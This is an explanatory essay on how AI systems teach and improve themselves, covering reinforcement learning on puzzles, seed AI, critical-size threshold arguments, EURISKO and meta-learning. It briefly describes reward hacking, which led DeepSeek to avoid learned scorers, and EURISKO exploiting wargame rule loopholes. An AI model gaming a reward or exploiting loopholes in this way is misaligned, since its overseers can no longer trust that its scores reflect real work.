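# How AI systems might teach and improve themselves from a starting capability

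## What it means for an AI system to teach itself

An AI system teaches itself when it produces some of the material, judgements or methods that later improve it, instead of receiving all of them from people. Researchers have wanted to build such systems for decades, and in the last few years self-teaching has become an ordinary way to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them posted in 2026. They complain that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" cover different things. A model that rereads its draft and fixes a slip has little in common with a program that rewrites its own code, but both are described as self-improving.

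### A model that learns number puzzles

In the game Countdown, a player gets a few numbers and has to combine them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small language models on this game, which is simple enough to show every part of how a model teaches itself.

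A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The formula's adjustable numbers, called weights, store what the model has learned in training, and each of these two models has about three billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The text includes many sums and explanations of sums, and after pretraining the model can solve a few Countdown puzzles.

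Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, can improve it further. The model writes several attempts at a puzzle, each with a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning before the answer). A verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is the training signal, the only information about success or failure that affects the weights. For Countdown, the verifier can be a few lines of code that check whether the answer uses the right numbers, evaluate the expression, compare the result with the target, and return 1 or 0.

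The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a widely used version of the arithmetic. Its model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, receives an "advantage":

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a puzzle hit the target. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns only from puzzles that it sometimes solves, because if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the weights don't move.

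DeepSeek-AI's model R1-Zero, trained with this rule and no worked solutions to imitate during the reinforcement phase, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The outcome doesn't depend on the training method alone. Gandhi and colleagues trained both Countdown models for the same 250 steps from similarly low scores, and one reached about 60% while the other stopped near 30%.

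In these cases the verifier is outside the model, but a developer can also use the model itself, or a copy of it, to judge whether an answer looks right, and train on that judgment. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checkers with some guarantee of soundness and call the rest "judges". Many writers use "verifier" for both, and the broad sense is useful because much depends on whether a checker without that guarantee can do the same job as one with it.

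### Learning, redesign and building a successor

At least three different processes share the name "self-improvement", and the puzzle model can illustrate each of them.

An AI system can learn more within a fixed design, where its weights change but the procedure that changes them does not. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of a robot learning to grasp to distinguish the learner's state, meaning its policies and skills, from the improvement process, written φ. In fixed-process learning, the improvement process stays the same (φ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = φ<sub>*t*</sub>) however good the grasp becomes. All the learning in the Countdown experiment was fixed-process learning.

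An AI system can also change its own design. The puzzle model, for example, could edit its training code to write 64 attempts per puzzle instead of 16, or build itself a calculator. This is self-modification, and it may not help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose lowest level includes polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without getting better at anything. Above them are systems that improve within a fixed framework, and at the top are systems that improve their ability to improve. Only the top level is recursive in the full sense, and as of July 2026 the paper found no deployed system that had convincingly reached it. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) notes that several methods presented as recursive self-improvement only reuse revised tools or skill libraries, while the updating procedure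 stays fixed.

The system can also build a successor. The puzzle model would design and train another model, perhaps with a different architecture, and hand over to it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense in *When AI builds itself*, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), found that some companies use a much looser definition, which counts any AI feedback on model improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process doesn't have to run inside a single program. It can pass through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

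Most public discussion is about AI systems building their successors, which makes it easy to underrate how much a system can improve just by learning. Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, emphasizes this kind of learning in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He notes that mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data from outside. Similarly, humans made stone tools a hundred thousand years ago and now make nuclear weapons, with much the same brains. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that defines a learning system, and that code hardly changed. An AI that does AI research would correspond to early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which is not how humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Byrnes adds that language models have improved mostly because people gave them more layers,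 more data and better training.

The comparison shows that learning within a nearly fixed design can go a very long way. We can infer little from it about speed, because humans took thousands of generations, and it doesn't settle whether a language model is the right sort of design. Humans also had outside correction, since a badly made spear fails whatever its maker believes. And they changed how they learn, through writing, schools and controlled experiments, while the brain's design stayed nearly the same. A fixed design therefore seems to leave plenty of room for better learning methods built on top of it.

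People also disagree about where such learning would take place in a language model. Developers usually freeze a model's weights once they release it, so anything new has to go into the context window, the text that the model can draw on at one time. In the discussion of his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because it would start each new token from the same unchanged weights, and too many of the concepts depend on earlier ones for it to absorb them in one pass. One reply is that the model can write notes, and that with enough reinforcement learning those notes might serve much as changed weights would. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment. His argument is strongest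 for ideas far from anything in the training data, which may be a small part of what a self-teaching system needs.

### Three uses of "bootstrapping"

The word comes from the joke about lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps, and writers on AI use it for at least three things.

A model can improve by training on its own outputs. *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is the standard early example. The model writes out reasoning for many problems, and the developers use an answer key to select the reasoning that led to correct answers. For the problems it got wrong, they show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on both sets of reasoning and repeat the process.

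"Bootstrapping" a system can also mean starting it up, and claims that use the word this way are about what the system must have at launch. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which humans "only bootstrap the system" and the model then gathers data, reflects and refines itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" relies on the same sense and refers to a starting system that grows into a far stronger one.

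Writing on oversight focuses on making the overseer stronger. Someone who thinks for a long time about each decision may be able to supervise an agent slightly more capable than they are. That agent can then help to supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. Whether each step works depends on judgement and trust, which a rising test score does not establish. A lab could bootstrap a learner very successfully without making its overseer any stronger.

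### What people still supply

Some of these systems have names that suggest humans played no part. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that sets and solves its own programming problems, with "zero data" from outside. They describe the general scheme as improvement "entirely without human intervention". The claim is fair in the narrow sense that nobody gave the model a question or an answer during this phase, but people gave it a good deal else.

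Researchers gave the system a pretrained model, which had already learned from human text and code. They also chose the task and wrote the prompts and reward formulas. Zhao and colleagues fixed three types of problem: predict a program's output, find an input that yields a given output, or work out the program from examples. In the Countdown case, researchers decided that number puzzles were worth learning. Humans still choose the task in much more autonomous work. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment,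 but humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

These examples also rely on a checker. Countdown uses a few lines of code, Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter that runs the programs, and R1-Zero uses answer keys and test cases. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) classified more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed as working against a closed target that a machine can check. Choosing the checker also takes judgement. DeepSeek-AI decided not to score the reasoning tasks with a learned model because it had seen such scorers lead to reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

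It is easy to overlook that these systems relied on computing power that others paid for. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. The agents that worked on Anthropic's safety problem used about $18,000 of computing.

People also decide when to stop training and what to change along the way. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, and the model's accuracy jumped. That jump came from a person changing a setting, though the company writes of the model's "self-evolution". R1-Zero also began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. Its main reward depended on the final answer, so training was unlikely to correct this. People noticed, and for the next model, R1, they added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

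"Without external supervision" is therefore a matter of degree, and a useful description specifies which supports have been removed. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results and control release, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey falls in the middle group. The closed group may be larger than it looks, because one person did the sorting, largely by keyword, and companies' most advanced practice is visible only where they have published it. Yang and colleagues still count a system as self-improving if it relies on outside checkers and teacher models, provided that the loop runs without continuing human labels or corrections. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) instead requires that the system, once created, improve itself better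 than its human creators could improve it. People might still contribute a great deal to a system that meets this definition.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" is. The Countdown checker is an outside supervisor if the "self" is only the model, but part of a system that marks its own work if the "self" includes both. The facts are the same under either definition, so it is more useful to remove the supports one at a time and see what happens. The questions are then whether the puzzle model could learn a better way of learning and not just more puzzles, how far it would get without a program to check its sums, and what the people responsible for it could still check if it went a long way by reasoning that nobody had taught it.

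## The starting capability, and whether there is a threshold

The Countdown model could solve a few puzzles before anyone rewarded it for solving them, and it needed those successes to learn from. Every system that teaches itself likewise starts from a seed, which is the ability and learning machinery it has before it begins to improve itself.

How big the seed looks depends on which point in training you count as the start. Before pretraining, the Countdown model's seed is a training program and three billion random numbers, but by the start of reinforcement learning it also includes everything the model absorbed from human text. The later starting point is more useful here, since pretraining is mostly learning from people. Some disagreements about whether a small seed is enough are about which starting point to use.

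### From the child machine to seed AI

Alan Turing wanted to start with a small program because writing a complete one by hand would take too long. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need about fifty years, if they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead, and then educating it.

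Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank pages. He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in. A teacher would supply the rest. Rewards and punishments carry too little information to be enough, so the machine would also need some language in which to receive instructions. A human experimenter would improve the design by trying one child machine after another, keeping the better ones and working out what caused each weakness.

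In an early mailing-list message, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both its code and its architecture. It then uses its new intelligence to rewrite itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware. He developed the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001).

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a fuller account of what the seed has to contain. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence comes from many interdependent parts, and that a system missing one may not work at all. In his analogy, if five genes for the parts of an eye each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. He concluded that designers should put in every necessary part, however crude, to get a complete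 but very stupid mind, which can then use what intelligence it has to build more. This leaves a great deal to self-improvement, but people still have to work out which parts a mind needs.

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, wants a smaller stock of knowledge at the start. *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (Thórisson, 2017) has the designer supply the system's purposes and a small "seed" that gets its learning going. *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) adds two conditions. The seed must refer to variables that the system can observe from "birth", and anything new must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system already knows. For example, a robot that starts out tracking the positions of objects could learn about magnets, because magnets move things, but it could never learn about something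 that had no effect on anything it could observe or infer. The system begins with correlations, works towards causes, and stores what it learns as many small models that it can inspect and repair. It also needs the mechanisms for doing this from the start, so its full starting capability is larger than the knowledge Thórisson calls the seed.

These proposals require very different amounts of starting ability. A program that understands its own source code is already a decent programmer, while LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a seed AI that starts with minimal intelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions a "Catch 22" objection that self-improvement might need more than human ability to begin. *Milestones for GISAI*, a message on the same subject as Yudkowsky's 2001 work, suggests a way around this.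 It describes a first stage in which the system modifies itself without intelligence, a second in which it applies general intelligence to its own design, and a third in which its design skills reach human level or it gets more hardware. Under this plan, the seed can start as a poor programmer, but people have to supply most of the good ideas until it improves.

### Critical size

Turing also wondered whether a machine could develop new ideas from one it was given. He compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, each neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical" and produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, while a few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He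 didn't claim that this was a convincing argument.

Suppose, as in the analogy, that each idea leads on average to *k* more. One idea then produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, counting itself. When *k* is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 ideas for *k* = 0.5, 10 for *k* = 0.9 and 100 for *k* = 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. So there is a sharp threshold, but a system slightly below it can still produce many ideas. It would also be hard to tell from the first few rounds which side of the threshold a system was on.

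The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build machines in lectures from December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of a dozen or so kinds, which it picks up and joins together. It seemed obvious to him that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must contain a full description of them as well as rules for making them. That suggests complication falls with each generation. But it also seemed obvious to him that complication can rise, because today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

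Von Neumann proposed combining a general constructor, which can follow any description, with a device for copying descriptions. Such a machine can reproduce itself and can also build something more complicated than itself. He concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can only build simpler machines. Larger machines can build ones more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, for the kind of parts he had in mind.

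He admitted that he had no proper definition of complication, so this was closer to a conjecture than a theorem. It also covers only how a general constructor can build a better machine from a description, not where the description comes from. In evolution, descriptions change at random and the environment removes most of the bad ones. To improve itself, an AI system has to find good designs and recognise them, which is usually harder than building them.

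### The threshold argument

Applied to AI, the argument for a threshold needs five premises:

1. Systems differ in how good they are at improving AI systems, including themselves.
2. A weak enough system makes changes that do more harm than good, or can't tell which is which, so its errors compound and progress stops.
3. A strong enough system makes changes that are improvements on balance.
4. Each improvement leaves the system at least as able to find the next one.
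5. Neither the possible improvements nor the outside inputs, such as computing power, run out.

The first three premises imply that somewhere between the weak system and the strong one, the changes begin to help more than they harm, though this crossing point might be broad and messy. To conclude that improvement continues without limit, the argument also needs the last two premises, and people dispute the fourth most.

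Yampolskiy summarises a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that works by induction. If a first AI can build a slightly more capable second one, and the second can do the same, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Yampolskiy also gives an example where this fails. A program that makes other programs run faster could be run on its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds have nothing left to improve. The program satisfies the third premise at the start but still stops improving. In a message about milestones for seed AI, Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that growth would be at least exponential in the early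 stages.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a version of the threshold that concerns thinking rather than redesign. In his essays on "capability amplification", an agent gets more time and can hand parts of a question to copies of itself. Some agents might reach any level of ability this way, given enough time. Others would hit a ceiling, because no combination of the small steps they can take would produce certain insights. An agent with no such ceiling is above the universality threshold. The name comes from computing, where a fairly simple machine can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory, but machines below that level can't.

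A chess program is below this threshold, as a million copies of it could work together for a century without doing any number theory. Humans seem more likely to be above it. Anyone with enough paper can carry out any algorithm, and generations of people have built up sciences that none of them could have invented alone. But someone who works through a program by hand without understanding it has no reason to trust the answer. Humanity may also be above the threshold while one person thinking for an hour is not. For a language model, a lot depends on whether it can split a hard problem into parts it can handle and notice when a part has gone wrong. Christiano cares about this question partly because he hopes to use the same process to bootstrap the overseer.

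### EURISKO

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program meant to do some of this. An earlier program of his, AM, used heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next) to explore elementary mathematics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) explains that AM was apparently limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. To fix this, Lenat designed EURISKO to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore, as he describes in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983). Its heuristics could examine and change other heuristics, and its control code was open to change as well.

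AM had changed concepts by making small edits to code in the programming language LISP, which often produced something sensible because LISP and mathematics are closely related. When Lenat applied similar edits to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He had to design a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. In that language, small changes usually produced meaningful variants. So a good way of writing heuristics down was part of the seed, and most of it came from a person.

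EURISKO's best-known success was in a naval wargame where players design a fleet of futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and supplied what looked like a good fleet. The program changed the design, simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and turned the lessons into new design rules. It won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Its discoveries were mostly loopholes. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first cut.

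Lenat went through the program's results after every 12 hours or so of running and removed the heuristics he thought were wrong or undesirable. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

People who write about seed AI often say that EURISKO's self-made heuristics stopped producing useful results. Lenat's paper reports that in mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand in roughly 500 hours, and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. None of these heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Whenever the program edited its own control code, it introduced a bug.

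This fits the idea that EURISKO was below the threshold and relied on a person to remove its errors before they compounded, but it doesn't prove it. Lenat suggests that the results in mathematics were poor because so many great minds had already explored the field. The wargame was nearly unexplored, and each simulated battle provided quick external feedback. EURISKO may have been above the threshold for designing fleets and below it for mathematics.

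### Five votes

A small calculation shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent, so one mistake makes the next no more likely. Ask it each question five times and take the majority answer. The probability that the majority is right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer independently has probability *p* of being correct. The majority answer is correct about 68% of the time when *p* = 0.6, but only about 32% of the time when *p* = 0.4. Voting improves accuracy when *p* is above 0.5, reduces it when *p* is below 0.5, and has no effect when *p* is exactly 0.5.

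Now suppose that the system trains on its majority answers until it gives them at the first attempt, and then repeats the process. Over three rounds, a system that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 68%, 81% and then 95%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 32%, 19% and then 5%. Without anyone supplying a correct answer, a modest difference in starting accuracy decides whether the system ends up nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

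The threshold is 50% only because the questions have two possible answers. If a question has hundreds of possible answers and a system's errors are spread over many of them, a system that is right 30% of the time may still give the right answer more often than any other answer, and then voting helps.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again, so its five answers may be little better than one. Correlated errors can even make voting harmful. A system that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half averages 60%, as before. Voting over five answers raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, for a new average of about 58%. If the system keeps training on its own majority answers, it will move towards being confidently right on the first half and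 confidently wrong on the second. Each question here has its own threshold, so the average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help.

### The logic-puzzle study

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on real models. It used puzzles about islands where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For instance, if A says "B and I are both knaves", A must be lying, so A is a knave and B is a knight. Each puzzle has one correct solution, and adding people makes it harder.

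Each model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then, with a different prompt, judged each answer sixteen times. In the standard setting, an answer counted as good if at least 60% of its judgments were "correct" and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". Training made the good answers more probable relative to the bad ones and left out the rest. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. Training used no reference solutions, so a model that judged badly would learn from its own mistakes.

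| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 17.3% | 19.4% | 12% |
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 31.0% | 40.7% | 31% |
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | 47.5% | 51.1% | 8% |

The smallest model's gain, to 8.4%, appeared at only one of the four levels of agreement that Qi and colleagues tried for accepting a verdict. The other three lowered the model's accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. They infer from the Gemma results that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its judgements help more than they harm.

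I treat that number as a rough description of three models. None of the Gemma models started between 8% and 31%, so the data don't show where in that range a threshold would be. The Qwen model started at 17% and gained a little, which counts against a fixed threshold at 30%. Qi and colleagues also note that other studies found gains from self-training in models with only 1.5 or 3 billion weights, and suggest that the result may depend heavily on the subject or the family of models.

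Starting accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 12.5% when its attempts were judged by an answer key instead of by the model itself. It could therefore learn from its attempts, and its own judgement was a large part of the problem. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, while the smallest model accepted 16 and 15.

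From these figures we can estimate the ratio of useful training pairs, which mark a correct answer good and a wrong one bad, to harmful pairs, which do the reverse. The ratio is (26/24) ÷ (21/29), or about 1.5, for the larger model and about 1.1 for the smallest. It depends only on how well the model tells correct answers from wrong ones, not on how many puzzles it solves. The sample is so small that if the smallest model had accepted one more wrong answer, its useful pairs would not have outnumbered the harmful ones.

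Asking for more verdicts did little to improve accuracy. In a separate test on 60 questions at a time, Qi and colleagues compared single verdicts with a majority of three, for two models, two kinds of problem and four prompts. Accuracy always changed by less than two percentage points. With one prompt, the 27-billion-weight Gemma model judged 75% of the logic-puzzle answers correctly. A majority of three independent verdicts would have been right about 84% of the time, but the actual majority was still right only 75% of the time, as happens when verdicts tend to be wrong about the same answers. Repeated verdicts were still of some use, because discarding answers on which the sixteen verdicts were split made the remaining verdicts more accurate.

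### One threshold or many

The same test suggests that the threshold depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. The 4-billion-weight model's verdicts were right 53% to 60% of the time on the logic puzzles, depending on the prompt, and 81% to 89% of the time on competition mathematics. For the 27-billion-weight model, rewording the prompt was enough to raise its accuracy as a judge of the logic puzzles from 68% to 90%.

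A general threshold could still exist if some broad skill, such as checking one's own reasoning, carried over to most tasks once a system had enough of it. Christiano's universality would need something like that. The logic-puzzle study covers only a few small models and a narrow set of problems, so it can't rule this out. But for now it seems more natural to expect many thresholds, which systems cross earlier on tasks where mistakes are easy to recognise.

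If so, the threshold that matters for recursive self-improvement is the one for AI research, which is a mixture of tasks. A system might be good enough at writing code and running experiments but not good enough at judging which results to believe. A person who supplied only that judgement, as Lenat did for EURISKO every morning, could keep the process going. It would be hard to tell from the results whether the system had crossed the threshold.

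## Learning how to learn

Practice made the Countdown models better at number puzzles but did not change their training procedure. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, improves the procedure so that later tasks take less experience to learn.

### Two loops

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single task. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures the results, and changes how the inner loop learns. With Countdown, the inner loop would be the 250 steps of training. An outer loop could repeat those steps with different settings and kinds of puzzle, keep the settings that led to the best final accuracy, and vary them again.

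In symbols, the outer loop searches for

*φ*<sub>best</sub> = arg max<sub>*φ*</sub> E<sub>*τ*∼*p*</sub> [ *J<sub>τ</sub>*( Learn<sub>*φ*</sub>(*D<sub>τ</sub>*) ) ]

Here *τ* is a task drawn from a collection *p*, and *D<sub>τ</sub>* is the limited experience the learner gets on it. *φ* is whatever determines how the learner learns, so Learn<sub>*φ*</sub>(*D<sub>τ</sub>*) is the learner that results from that experience. *J<sub>τ</sub>* is its score on the task afterwards. E means the average over tasks, and "arg max" picks the *φ* with the highest average. The limit on experience matters because with unlimited practice even a slow procedure might reach a high score, and the outer loop would do little to select for faster ones.

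The best sign that a system has learned to learn is that it needs less experience than before to learn an unfamiliar task. A high score on a new task is weaker evidence, since the system may simply know more. If two learners both start at 10% on a new kind of puzzle, and one needs 1,000 attempts to reach 60% while the other needs 100, the second is the better learner. If it had started at 60%, that would only have shown that it already knew how to do the puzzle. Knowledge and learning ability are hard to separate in practice, because knowledge also speeds up learning. Someone who speaks Spanish learns Italian quickly, partly because the two languages have a lot in common.

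### A learning procedure inside a network

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built an early system in which both loops are easy to see. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its activations, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives its current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and whether the attempt has ended. The activations carry over between attempts at a task and reset only when the task changes.

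The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all attempts at a task. A network that explores on the first attempt and uses what it found on the second gets a higher total than one that treats each attempt separately. Training therefore favours weights that carry out a learning procedure in the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network stores everything it learns about a new task in its activations.

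One test used imaginary slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The player must divide a fixed number of pulls between finding the best machine and using it. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that people derived mathematically for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won about 439 times, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched them. This suggests that the network was capable of the better procedure but the outer loop had failed to find it.

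They also trained a network on small mazes, with two attempts at each. On mazes it had never seen, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. This improvement counts as learning under the test, because the network could not have known beforehand where the target was. On the third, fourth and fifth attempts, successful routes averaged 43 or 44 steps. The outer loop had rewarded performance over only two attempts, which may be why the network got no better after the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied a lot.

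### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can do something similar. Suppose a prompt contains "red → 3, green → 5, violet → 6" followed by "orange →". A model that answers 6 has inferred from three examples, without any change to its weights, that each number is the count of letters in the word.

The inner loop here is the model reading its prompt, and pretraining seems to act as the outer loop, although the model is trained only to predict text. Documents are full of small patterns, such as a table whose later rows follow the earlier ones. A model that can pick up a pattern from earlier in a document makes better predictions, so training strengthens the weights that let it do so.

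It is often hard to tell whether a model has learned a task from the examples in its prompt or recognised it from pretraining, so invented rules are a fairer test than familiar ones. Adding more examples doesn't always improve performance. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites several studies in which it levelled off or got worse as the prompt grew longer, and notes that some researchers consider this kind of learning shallow.

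### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Both of these systems store knowledge and the learning procedure in the same weights. A cleaner test would start every new learner from random weights, so that only the procedure could carry over. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, permits this test. It replaces the formula in a reinforcement learning algorithm with a second neural network, the meta-network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*).

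An agent plays a game and produces probabilities for its actions, along with predictions that have no preset meaning. The meta-network takes in the actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent. An ordinary training step then moves the agent's outputs towards those targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. After several updates, the outer loop measures how much reward the agent gets and traces back through the updates to calculate which small changes to the meta-network would have increased it. Hundreds of agents can do this in parallel, each in its own environment, all sharing one meta-network.

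Oh and colleagues trained a first version of their rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then applied it unchanged to two sets of games not used in its training. They trained a second version, Disco103, on 103 environments, and also tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), was trained only on toy problems and still did reasonably well on Atari.

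*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips for 60 hours, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried a much smaller search of 225 million steps. He replaced the human-designed games with 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks, then froze the resulting rule and used it to train new agents on six human-designed tasks. The table gives the average score of five agents per rule after 4 million steps (higher is better). DQN is a standard human-designed algorithm.

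| Task | Gaspard's rule before the search | Gaspard's rule after it | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Every agent began with random weights and had the same amount of experience, so the difference between the first two columns comes from the rule. The outer loop did learn something about learning, but the rule it found in this single search on a small budget was worse than DQN on all six tasks. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of them. The agents here were small networks that took in lists of numbers, whereas Disco103 was learned by training larger networks on images, so its weaker results may be due more to the change of setting than to the rule.

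Disco103 also has its own memory, which changes while an agent trains. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied this memory in a simple game of catching a falling object. With the memory working, agents learned well when he multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory after every update, they learned well only if the multiplier was between 1 and 1,000.

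Luo also tested how well agents recover when the game's controls suddenly reverse. Disco103 appeared to adapt much better than DQN, but DQN was learning from a different-sized store of past experience. When the stores were the same size, DQN adapted slightly better. Comparisons of learning speed can easily go wrong this way, because how fast a system adapts depends on its old data as well as its learning rule.

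### A model that writes its own study material

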